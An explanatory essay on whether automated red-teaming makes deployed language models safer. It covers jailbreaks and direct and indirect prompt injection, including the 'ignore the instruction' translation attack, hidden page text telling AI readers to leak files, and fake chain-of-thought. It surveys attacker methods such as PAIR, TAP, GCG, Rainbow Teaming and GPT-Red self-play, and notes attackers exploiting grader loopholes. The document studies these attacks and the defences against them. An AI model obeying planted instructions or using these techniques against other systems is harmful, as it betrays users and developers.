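# Does automated red-teaming make deployed language models safer, and can it run out of jailbreaks to find?

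## The claim and the terms it uses

Automated red-teaming is the use of AI systems to search for inputs that make a language model misbehave. Developers do it to find failures before anyone exploits them. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which describes the practice at the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used "red-teaming" to mean both probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or by machine, and then updating the model to stop it producing them. Probing alone identifies failures but doesn't fix them. Large developers now spend heavily on both activities and credit them with making their products more secure. It is less clear whether the products people use become safer as a result, and whether such a search could ever run out of failures to find.

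A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and decline some requests. The model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The sequence starts with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the company running the service, followed by the user's message and any accompanying documents. An agent is a language model with tools that let it search the web, read email, edit files or run code. The result of each action is added to the text the model uses to choose its next action.

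The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of these systems' security weaknesses to that single sequence. It carries both data and instructions, so a person who controls some of the data can slip instructions into that data. Databases have had a similar flaw, known as SQL injection, for decades. A visitor to a website types a command into a box meant for a name, and the database runs it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

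A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid. Suppose a user wants to know how to steal a car and asks a chatbot, which declines to explain. The user then asks for a scene in a novel where an old thief teaches an apprentice, and the chatbot writes one that includes the working details.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey. It is direct if the user types it. Riley Goodside, a programmer, demonstrated the attack on a translation prompt, and Willison (2022) then named it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A developer can build a translation service by putting an instruction to translate before whatever the user enters. Goodside entered a request to ignore that instruction and print a silly phrase, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. The fault was that GPT-3 followed the user's instruction instead of the developer's,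 even though the phrase itself was harmless.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker needs no access to the conversation, only a way to leave text in a web page, email, file or tool output that somebody's agent will read. In a harmless case, a recipe page could contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that asks any AI reader to reply in Spanish, so a user who wanted an English summary gets a Spanish one. An attacker could use the same method to steal the user's private files by writing a line that asks for them. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how people construct these attacks, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections.

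The border between a jailbreak and a direct injection is disputed because the user types both. NIST classes both as attacks by the system's own user, while Willison considers them different problems. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) offers the most usable test, which is whether the request would be acceptable in some other setting. Revealing a company's pricing algorithm might be acceptable during an internal audit, so extracting it from a customer chatbot is an injection. Help with a biological weapon is unacceptable in every setting, so obtaining it is a jailbreak. By this test, a model that is secure against jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to direct injection, and there is no obvious reason to expect security against direct injection to prevent jailbreaks. The strongest published results for automated red-teaming concern prompt injection, so they do not automatically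 apply to harmful content.

The two kinds of attack also differ in what counts as a good defence. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent facing an indirect injection has to ignore the planted text and still finish the job its user gave it. An agent that halted at every suspicious sentence would be useless as an assistant, and anyone able to send it an email could stop it working. At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) scored the two kinds of attack differently. In their jailbreak exercises, the score measures how close the model's answer comes to a maximally harmful one, and the model under attack does well by refusing or by giving a safe version of the answer. In their injection exercises, the model should both resist the attack and complete the original task.

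Grading also differs, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, while a program can usually check whether an agent sent the file or deleted the folder. Somebody still has to write a check for each case, since an injection can aim at any behaviour the user did not want. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) gives the lack of a single grader for all those goals as one reason earlier automated methods struggled with indirect injection.

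### Five links that must all hold

The claim that automated red-teaming makes deployed models safer is a chain of five claims, all of which must be true for it to hold.

1. The search finds real failures. The attacker (the model that searches) has to break the defender (the model under attack) in a way that would matter outside the test. Wallace and colleagues throw out attacks that alter parts of the agent's surroundings no outsider could reach, since an attacking model can otherwise score points by cheating.

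2. Somebody repairs them. This sounds trivial and isn't. In August 2025 Willison went through a run of security disclosures about coding agents and found that in "an alarming number of cases" the vendor had not fixed the problem within 90 or 120 days. His guess was that the fixes would have cost too much of what made the tools useful.

3. The repair works on attacks that played no part in it. A model can learn to recognise the particular attacks in its training data and stay open to others, so the test that counts is a held-out one, on attacks, tasks or whole domains that the developer kept out of training.

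4. Attackers in the world are hindered. Laboratory attackers differ from real ones in both directions. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, an attack-search system they built, tell the attacker exactly what the user is doing and allow it many tries; they point out that a real attacker rarely knows the target so well and risks detection with each failure. But a real attacker also chooses the ground, and Wallace and colleagues concede that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that their attacking model would not consider.

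5. The model stays useful. In the experiments of Ganguli and colleagues the models that proved hardest to attack were ones that drafted sixteen answers and showed only the two least harmful, and those models tended to be harmless by being evasive. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement of its latest attacking model, has a plain warning on the point: cutting back what a model will do leaves attackers less to aim at, and OpenAI declines to count that as "useful robustness".

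A developer can measure the first, third and fifth links in its own laboratory, where it controls both the attacks and the defenses. The fourth is harder to measure because it depends on people who do not report their failures.

### What running out of jailbreaks could mean

Literally exhausting the space of jailbreaks would mean that no string of text works any more. Damianakis and Psounis's survey gives the size of that search for injections, and the arithmetic is the same for any kind of attack. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are some 10²⁵⁰ different strings of 50 tokens, which is two or three sentences of text. A machine that had tried a billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷ of them, so no search can try them all. Random sampling spends nearly all its attempts on strings that do nothing, and making small changes to known attacks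 keeps the search close to where it started. A model's output is also partly random, so a string that fails once may succeed on the tenth try. A mathematical guarantee could in principle cover every string at once, but the existing guarantees only limit what an agent may do with the data it reads. The model inside the agent remains as likely as before to mistake data for instructions.

A more reasonable reading is that no new technique is left to find, where a technique is how an attack works, as distinct from its wording. A search might reach that point, because effective attacks are not arbitrary strings. Damianakis and Psounis asked which parts of an injected text an attacker can change while keeping the same request. They arrived at six classes, which they divided into 34 techniques (few enough for a search to work through) and 131 recognisable surface forms. They labelled 8,663 attack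 templates with the scheme and compared it with 44 earlier classifications. None of the 1,488 categories in those classifications needed a seventh class.

There are reasons to be cautious about treating this set as finite. The survey presents its six classes as a working approximation and predicts that the lower levels will grow. The version used in the AutoPI experiments a month later already had 132 surface forms. A classification can also hide new techniques by placing them in old classes. An attack that escalates gently over many turns of conversation looked new when it appeared, but the scheme files it under commitment, an old persuasion tactic. Whether an attack counts as new therefore depends partly on how fine the categories are, and "no new class" is a much weaker finding than "no new technique". Attackers also combine techniques. The median template in the hand-built benchmarks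 uses three, and there are 5,984 ways to choose three from 34. Finally, the scheme covers injections. It borrows several constructions from jailbreak research but leaves out collections of plain harmful requests, so its counts are not counts of jailbreaks.

Coverage is the share of existing techniques that a search has found. Exhaustion is the state in which further search, by any method, finds no new technique that works. This is a demanding standard, because one method can fail where another succeeds. The AutoPI paper cites a test of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on a set of scenarios, each with a task, a place where the attacker may write, and a harmful goal. The model held out in 60% of scenarios against an attacker that had 150 attempts and could adapt freely, but in only 36% when the testers restricted the attacker to forging turns of conversation. The freer search had left much of that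 technique unused, so its failures were not a sign that the attacks were running out.

The phrase can also mean that attacks still exist, but the chance of success per unit of attacker effort, measured in attempts, money or hours, has become negligible. This is probably the goal developers have in mind, given that OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly that prompt injection can be contained rather than solved. It can be measured by plotting the share of scenarios an attacker breaks against the number of attempts it makes, though "negligible" needs a figure, since small chances add up over many attempts.

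Attackers can run out of techniques without running out of easy attacks, and the reverse is also possible. A model with one remaining weakness that works every time has almost no techniques left to find, but it is still easy to attack. Forty weaknesses that each work once in ten million attempts may leave a model safe enough for most purposes. Both conditions are worth testing because evidence could bear on either one, by showing how often further search finds a new technique or how steeply the effort needed for a successful attack rises.

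### From hand testing to trained attackers

Users exposed early failures. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after people goaded it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers, and the company admitted to "a critical oversight". Researchers responded by writing test cases themselves or paying others to write them. The collection that Ganguli and colleagues released in 2022 is a large-scale example of this hand testing. It contains 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers, and workers on the main platform earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Around 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks, so the collection's variety depended largely on how inventive they were.

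Earlier that year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had used one language model to attack another. The attacker writes questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) flags the offensive answers. Half a million questions to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Most of the questions were innocuous, so these were mostly offensive replies to ordinary questions rather than jailbreaks in the sense above. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply it drew, and the rate rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker was mostly producing variations of one successful question, a problem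 called mode collapse. Perez and colleagues warned against treating the method as a way to find every failure.

Nearly three years later, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) still described automated attackers as prone to repeating known strategies or producing new ones that did not work, and proposed an extra reward for attacks unlike earlier ones. By then attention was moving from offensive chatbot replies to agents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company used automated red-teaming with reinforcement learning to find and patch weaknesses in a browser agent that the public was already using. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker trained with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. OpenAI still uses human and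 outside red-teamers alongside it, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

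## How an attacking model is built and how it searches

GPT-Red and the question-writer that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 use the same loop. The attacker proposes text, the defender responds, a grader scores the response, and the score shapes the next proposal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop as the common structure of most attacks that adapt to their target, including those people write by hand. The methods differ in what the attacker starts from, what it gets back after each attempt and what it keeps. These choices affect the resources a search needs and determine which attacks it can find.

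The feedback an attacker gets from the target model depends on its level of access. An attacker with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker without the weights may still see the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Most outsiders see only the finished text. A developer testing its own model can have all of this, which is one of its few advantages over the attackers it is defending against.

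### Models that revise their own attempts

The simplest attacker is an ordinary chat model with instructions to attack another one. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, PAIR, in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The instructions give the attacker a harmful goal and one of three approaches: logical argument, appeal to authority or role-play. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers with no memory of earlier attempts, and a judge model decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the prompt, the answer and the verdict go into the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker writes a new prompt with a note on how it improves on the last one. The attacker's weights never change, so whatever it learns about the target is stored only in that history and is lost when the run ends.

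Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so no goal took more than 90 queries. On a set of 100 harmful requests, PAIR got Vicuna-13B, an open model, to answer 88%, using about ten queries per success. It succeeded on 48% of them with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 and 0% with Claude 2. All of these models are long out of date, but the same attacker's success rate varied widely with the target.

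Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's single line of attempts into a branching tree and called the result TAP. In each round, the attacker writes several variations of each remaining prompt. An evaluator model discards the variations it considers unlikely to work, and only the rest go to the target. The highest-scoring prompts are kept for the next round.

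Mehrotra and colleagues then removed the two additions, branching and pruning, one at a time. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, but on only 48% when it was limited to one variation per round. Without the evaluator's pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the number of queries nearly doubled.

Both methods are now components of larger systems. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent from their security company, Dreadnode. The agent takes a goal in plain language and picks from a library of more than 45 attacks, including TAP. It can combine these with over 450 prompt transformations, such as translation or encoding. In a demonstration against Meta's Llama Scout, about 85% of attacks succeeded. A tool like this can quickly check a model against many combinations of known techniques,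 but it is less suited to finding techniques outside its library.

### Evolution and archives

Other methods evolve attacks over several generations. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a human-written jailbreak and has a language model reword it many times to produce a population of prompts. Each prompt is scored by the probability that the target's reply will open by agreeing to the request. The highest-scoring prompts pass into the next generation unchanged. The rest come from parents drawn at random, with better odds for higher scores. Pairs of parents swap sentences, and a language model rewrites some of the offspring. The program also identifies words that appear in high-scoring prompts and uses them to replace near-synonyms elsewhere. When the search worked only with whole sentences, it stopped improving, and adding the word-level search let it improve again.

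Liu and colleagues wanted to stay close to a prompt that had already worked, because that makes the search much smaller. The drawback is that prompts derived from one jailbreak mostly use its technique, however different their wording. Later versions refine how prompts are varied and scored, but this limitation mostly remains. *ForgeDAN* (2025), for instance, changes characters, words and sentences, and scores candidates by meaning instead of by overlapping words.

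*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues at Google, 2026) offers one way to keep an evolutionary search from repeating itself. It addresses a slightly different problem, in which somebody has already planted injections in an agent's email or documents, and it evolves ordinary-looking user requests until the agent encounters an injection. Whenever PI-Hunter exposes one, it applies a temporary patch, perhaps by cutting off the contaminated source, so the next generation of requests can score only by finding a different injection.

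*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) keeps its archive of prompts varied by arranging them in a grid, with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. At each step the program takes a prompt from the grid and chooses a different cell to aim at, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A model rewrites the prompt to fit the new category and then the new style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the target's answer to the cell's current prompt. The program then stores whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer in the cell.

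The judge compares pairs because a numerical score has a maximum. Once several prompts reach it, the score can't be used to rank them and the search stops improving. The program also found more working attacks when it borrowed between cells than when it wrote each prompt from scratch or only reworked prompts within their own cells. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2 and Llama 3 drew unsafe answers, as did 98% of those in the archives for two other open models.

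A full grid doesn't show that a search has found everything. The researchers chose the ten styles and wrote example prompts for each, so an attack in an eleventh style has no cell. Rainbow Teaming can show that every style on a list still works somewhere, which helps a developer decide what to repair, but the list has to come from outside the search.

### Gradient search over tokens

All of the methods so far produce readable text, since language models write it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, does not. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request as it was and attached a string of extra tokens to the end, which a program then altered one token at a time. The program minimises a loss,

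L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where x is the whole input including the extra tokens, and y is an opening phrase in which the model agrees to help. A low loss means that the model is likely to begin by agreeing. Zou and colleagues aimed at the opening alone because a model that has started to comply usually carries on.

Tokens are discrete, so a program can't adjust them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, as it can with the pixels of an image. GCG instead uses that direction, the gradient, as a rough guide for listing possible replacement tokens at every position in the string. It draws a random batch of replacements from those lists, computes the true loss for each, keeps the best one and repeats the process. To find a string that works on many requests, it adds up the losses over several requests, bringing in a new one each time the current string succeeds on the old ones. It can also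 add up losses over several models.

GCG needs far more queries than PAIR. In a comparison by Chao and colleagues, GCG ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates in each, or about 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR used at most 90. GCG also needs the target's weights. Zou and colleagues partly got around this by building strings on small open models and trying them on commercial ones. The strings worked on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of requests to Claude. They are usually gibberish, so a filter that measures how improbable a text is can easily catch them.

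Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods "still unreliable" for language models and generally recommend searching in ordinary text. Research on gradient methods continues, however. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), for example, tests placing the tokens at the start of a prompt instead of the end. These methods matter to any claim that jailbreaks have run out because they can reach inputs that no person, and no model trained on human writing, would try. A search by language models could find nothing while such inputs still worked.

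### Training the attacker

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. A prompted attacker forgets what it learned at the end of a run, whereas a trained one carries it in its weights to the next target. A widely used recipe is group-relative policy optimisation, and its arithmetic explains a good deal about how these attackers behave. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal. Each gets a reward r, which in the plainest version is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then computes an advantage for each attack,

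A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and adjusts the weights to make attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less so. Suppose 4 attacks out of 16 succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. It therefore needs an opponent that it can beat some of the time.

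This formula doesn't reward an attack for being new. The fiftieth use of a trick that works earns as much as the first use of a different one, which encourages mode collapse. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the point in the training loop where the narrowing starts, following up *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which had tried to reproduce the effect with open models. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker on harmful-content jailbreaks and measured how far apart its attacks on the same goal were, compared with their spread before training. By the attacker's twelfth update, the spread had halved against a fixed defender but fallen by only 11% against a defender that was also training. After 24 attacker updates, the spread was similar in the two runs, at 52% and 55% of the original, and in both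 runs at least 80% of the attacks opened with the same four words.

A changing defender delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Tava's best explanation is that the attacker was rewarded only for success. Attacks resembling earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks, whether or not the defender had just changed, so the attacker drifted towards them. The experiment was small, with one run per condition and fairly light training of the defender, but the result is what we would expect from the formula.

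The obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward term for this. It helped in one set-up, but in the set-up that had worked best without it, training collapsed for unexplained reasons. OpenAI addressed the problem in GPT-Red by changing the attacker's opponents.

### What GPT-Red may edit and see

OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues mixed some ordinary tasks into the attack training so that GPT-Red would stay good at following instructions, coding and being honest.

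Most of the scenarios are adapted from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its products. An agent searches the web, reads somebody's email or calendar, calls a developer's functions or works on a code repository. The training system interrupts the agent and lets GPT-Red alter something the agent is about to read. GPT-Red may change one tool result, such as a single search result, or a few unimportant files, such as a market report the agent has downloaded for a slide deck. It is not allowed to change the file that holds the user's standing instructions. Some scenarios also limit the length of the attack or require it to match the format of the text it replaces.

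GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original version of whatever it will alter. It can also query the defender a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did, and often the token probabilities too. Wallace and colleagues present this as a realistic attacker, which seems generous because real attackers usually know little about the target. The extra information helps with finding and repairing weaknesses, but it makes it harder to estimate how often real attackers would succeed.

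GPT-Red queries the defender through a purpose-built tool. It writes an attack into a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool puts the text into the scenario, runs the defender and returns what happened, along with comments from models acting as judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again without rewriting the whole attack. It also has a terminal, so it can write programs that test attacks automatically. In one published example, it presented the same short message in five ways, ran each version against the defender five times and counted the outcomes. In another, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the range of possible values.

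Wallace and colleagues tested how much the tool helped a model with no attack training. The model, which OpenAI had trained to help without refusing, used direct injections to try to make defenders break their system prompts. One version made independent attempts, and the other used the tool to refine its attacks in sequence. For the same number of queries, refinement broke the defender more often, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose. In 2023, PAIR had achieved good results with 30 fresh starts and hardly any refinement. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but newer models seem to benefit more from feedback.

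### The self-play loop

In self-play, the attacker and its defenders train at the same time, and each side provides the other's training tasks. Each round of GPT-Red's training has seven steps.

1. The system draws a scenario, made up of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the pool.
2. It chooses a place where the attacker may write and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It also gives the attacker the information that the scenario allows.
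3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one final attack. The system discards the rehearsals.
4. A mixture of programs and language models checks that the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. The system inserts the final attack and restarts the defender from that point.
6. Graders work out a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

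The fifth step runs the defender again, so an attack that succeeded once by chance in rehearsal may well fail in the run that counts. This should favour attacks that work reliably.

The attacker and defender have separate rewards because their goals aren't always direct opposites. In an indirect injection, GPT-Red earns its reward if it follows the rules of the scenario and achieves its goal, while the defender has to both resist the attack and finish the user's task. Both can lose if the defender ignores the attack but fails at the task. Direct injections often have one winner and one loser. A program checks whether the defender broke an instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and rewards the winner. In the jailbreak exercises, two filters guard against easy wins. One rejects any prompt that already contains the harmful material and asks for it in another form, such as a translation.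 The other rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

These checks matter because a trained attacker optimises whatever the graders measure, including their mistakes. In one attack that Wallace and colleagues publish, the defender's instructions forbid emoji and other symbols. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program treats the reply as a violation. This would count as a success even though it would harm no user. The researchers describe ambiguous cases like this as common tricks among their attackers.

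During training, the attacker's success rate rises, dips as the defender becomes more resistant, and rises again when the attacker finds a new kind of attack. Early attacks are blunt commands to ignore previous instructions. Later ones include what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought, in which the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. In controlled runs on direct injection, later versions of the attacker beat nearly every version of the defender, old or new, more often than earlier attackers did. This is good evidence of growing skill, because if the two models had only been cycling through the same strategies, later attackers would have lost the ability to beat old defenders. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others, and were more prone to mode collapse, much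 as in Tava's experiment.

Self-play against a single defender often collapsed. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by using many defenders, especially ones that were robust to different kinds of attack. With only one defender, an attacker that has found a trick that always works gets no extra reward for finding another. When defenders have different weaknesses, the same trick works against only some of them. The attacker can query a defender before committing to an attack, so it can learn to identify which one it is facing and choose its attack accordingly.

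To check this, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine defenders whose weights were fixed, then replayed the attacks it found for each defender against the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had tailored its attacks to the opponent. Tava's defender was also fixed in the run that collapsed soonest, so differences between opponents may protect variety better than changes in a single opponent. However, the two experiments used very different models, and nobody has tested the idea directly. The replays also don't show how many techniques the attacker was using. To judge that, Wallace and colleagues rely mainly on having read its attacks and found them diverse.

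### GPT-Red's results as an attacker

The main test used scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people competed to plant prompt injections. GPT-Red had not encountered the settings or goals in training. OpenAI rebuilt the contest internally, removed the contestants' attacks and had its models write new ones against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports in its announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%.

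The 84% figure is not a reliable guide to the chance that any one attack will work, because OpenAI's announcement and the technical paper describe it differently. The announcement counts scenarios, while the paper describes the same comparison in terms of an average attack success rate. An attacker that needs many attempts to break a scenario gets full credit when scenarios are counted, but much less when success is averaged over attempts.

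Part of GPT-Red's lead over the human contestants comes from testing attacks on the defender first, which any capable model with the right tool can do, and the rest comes from training. GPT-5.5, which had no attack training, did about as well as the humans when it could write only a single attack without testing anything on the defender. It did much better when it had a tool for querying the defender. GPT-Red did better still for the same number of queries, and it also tended to use the tool more.

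In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 attacked Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker made three complete runs through ten data-theft scenarios, and could take them in any order and apply what it had learned from one to the next. The two kept pace on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break more of the hard ones. Ten scenarios is a small number, and the defender was not OpenAI's strongest. Still, anyone who had run only GPT-5.5 might have concluded from its plateau that the attacks were running out, even though GPT-Red could find more.

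GPT-Red's attacks also worked on models it had not trained against. When the researchers replayed attacks from its training on other versions of GPT-5, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI has since used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and keeps GPT-Red itself inside the company so that real attackers don't gain its capabilities.

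Wallace and colleagues say that none of this makes GPT-Red better overall than people, who may still think of kinds of attack that it would not. The tests barely measure this, because in each of them somebody else had already chosen the system to attack and the goal. GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that take several turns, attacks hidden in images and harmful-content jailbreaks. Both the comparison with the human contestants and the test on the coding agent involved indirect prompt injection, so the 84% doesn't indicate how well GPT-Red could talk a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions.

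## What an attack success rate measures

Published attack success rates differ in what they count as an attempt and as a success. Some testers divide successes by attempts, which gives the chance that a single attempt works. Others report the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Wallace and colleagues use both measures in the same paper. They report the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds when they test how much the query tool helps an attacker, and an average over all attempts when they compare successive GPT models.

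Anthropic published both kinds of rate in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report released with the model in July 2026. An attacking tool called Shade, trained against earlier models, made 200 injection attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, with reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Against the older Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 23 scenarios. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the success rate fell more than twelvefold when measured by attempts but by less than half when measured by scenarios.

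The definition of an "attempt" also varies between studies. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a whole TAP tree search of up to three rounds as one attempt. In other studies, an attempt is a single message.

### From one attempt to a thousand

Suppose each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

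1 − (1 − p)^k.

Attempts are close to independent when an attacker repeatedly sends the same text to a model whose output is partly random. An attacker that learns from its failures should succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one whose account gets banned after the third try will succeed less often.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeed 0.05% of the time on average. If every scenario is equally weak, 1,000 attempts on each would break about 39% of them. If instead 0.5% of scenarios break 10% of the time and the rest never do, the average is still 0.05%, but 1,000 attempts on each would break only the weak scenarios, practically all of them, or about 0.5% of the total.

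Which of these is worse depends on the attacker. An attacker stuck with one randomly chosen scenario would much prefer the first case, but one who can search for a weak scenario would prefer the second, because a weak scenario fails after ten attempts on average, compared with 2,000 when the weakness is evenly spread. Concentrated failures also give the developer a short list of things to repair, while evenly spread ones make it more useful to limit how often anyone can try.

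For a given average success rate per attempt, and with independent attempts, the share of broken scenarios is largest when all scenarios are equally weak. Applying the formula to an average therefore gives a ceiling, and real results can fall well below it. The formula predicts about 27 broken scenarios for Opus 5 and all 40 for Opus 4.8, but Shade broke only 13 and 23. VentureBeat reported a similar gap in March 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, which would imply a success rate above 99% by the 24th attempt if weakness were uniform, but the rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. The same model didn't fail once in a constrained coding environment, so an average across both settings would not have matched the success rate in either.

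Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what uneven weakness does to the average as attempts accumulate. They used records of repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance of still having failed shrank exponentially with k, as the formula says it should. The success rate averaged over requests climbed much more slowly for most models, roughly following

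−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model. The easy requests break early, and what is left is a tail of requests with tiny values of p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this slow climb appears when the values of p near zero themselves follow a power law, and (under mild conditions) only then. Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits the explanation: every request broke within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no such tail, and its average rose faster.

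A developer can use this to forecast the success rate after more attempts by estimating p separately for each request and fitting a distribution to those estimates, rather than extending the curve of averages. On synthetic data, where Schaeffer and colleagues knew the true value of b, this cut the error in estimating it by about a factor of ten. The developer still has to guess the shape of the distribution's tail, because a request that has never succeeded could have a p of zero or a very small one, and a run of failures only sets an upper limit on p.

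### Comparing rates with different numbers of attempts

An attack success rate means little without k, the number of attempts it covers. On a set of injections collected from a public contest, Anthropic gives success rates within fifteen attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate for a single attempt is 3.1%, which would look close to Opus 5's 2.0% if the number of attempts were left out.

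In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG. But their method chose the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got one answer. With 392 tries, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

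Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was counted as successful by the judge. The best of 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues had tested on the same model reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used slightly different judges, but a method scored on its best result out of 50 should at least beat plain repetition.

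Some of those 160 requests were also harmless. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly broke no rule. The test counts an answer to a harmless request as a successful attack, even though the model should answer it.

### Who decides that an attack worked

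When achieving an attack's goal leaves a detectable trace, a program can judge whether the attack succeeded, using a separate check for each goal. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* describes a way to generate these checks automatically. The checks are consistent and take little compute, but they apply rules literally, so a trained attacker will find outputs that satisfy the rule as written but not as intended.

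The request for a reply in Chinese that tripped a ban on symbols is one of many such attacks. One of the attackers that Wallace and colleagues trained specialised in short messages with odd formatting, several languages or special characters, which exploit ambiguity in the defender's instructions or in the grader. OpenAI turned those attacks into one of the benchmarks it uses to compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1. Some failures on that benchmark are disagreements about what the rule meant, and a model could improve its score by learning the grader's interpretation. Another published attack aims to cause a real mistake, though hardly a security breach. It asks for a data structure nested 50 levels deep so that the defender will miscount the brackets and break an instruction to produce valid output.

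Grading noise matters more as models improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible. When they replayed the human contestants' injections against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but a person who checked it found that the grader was wrong, so the entire measured success rate came from a grading error.

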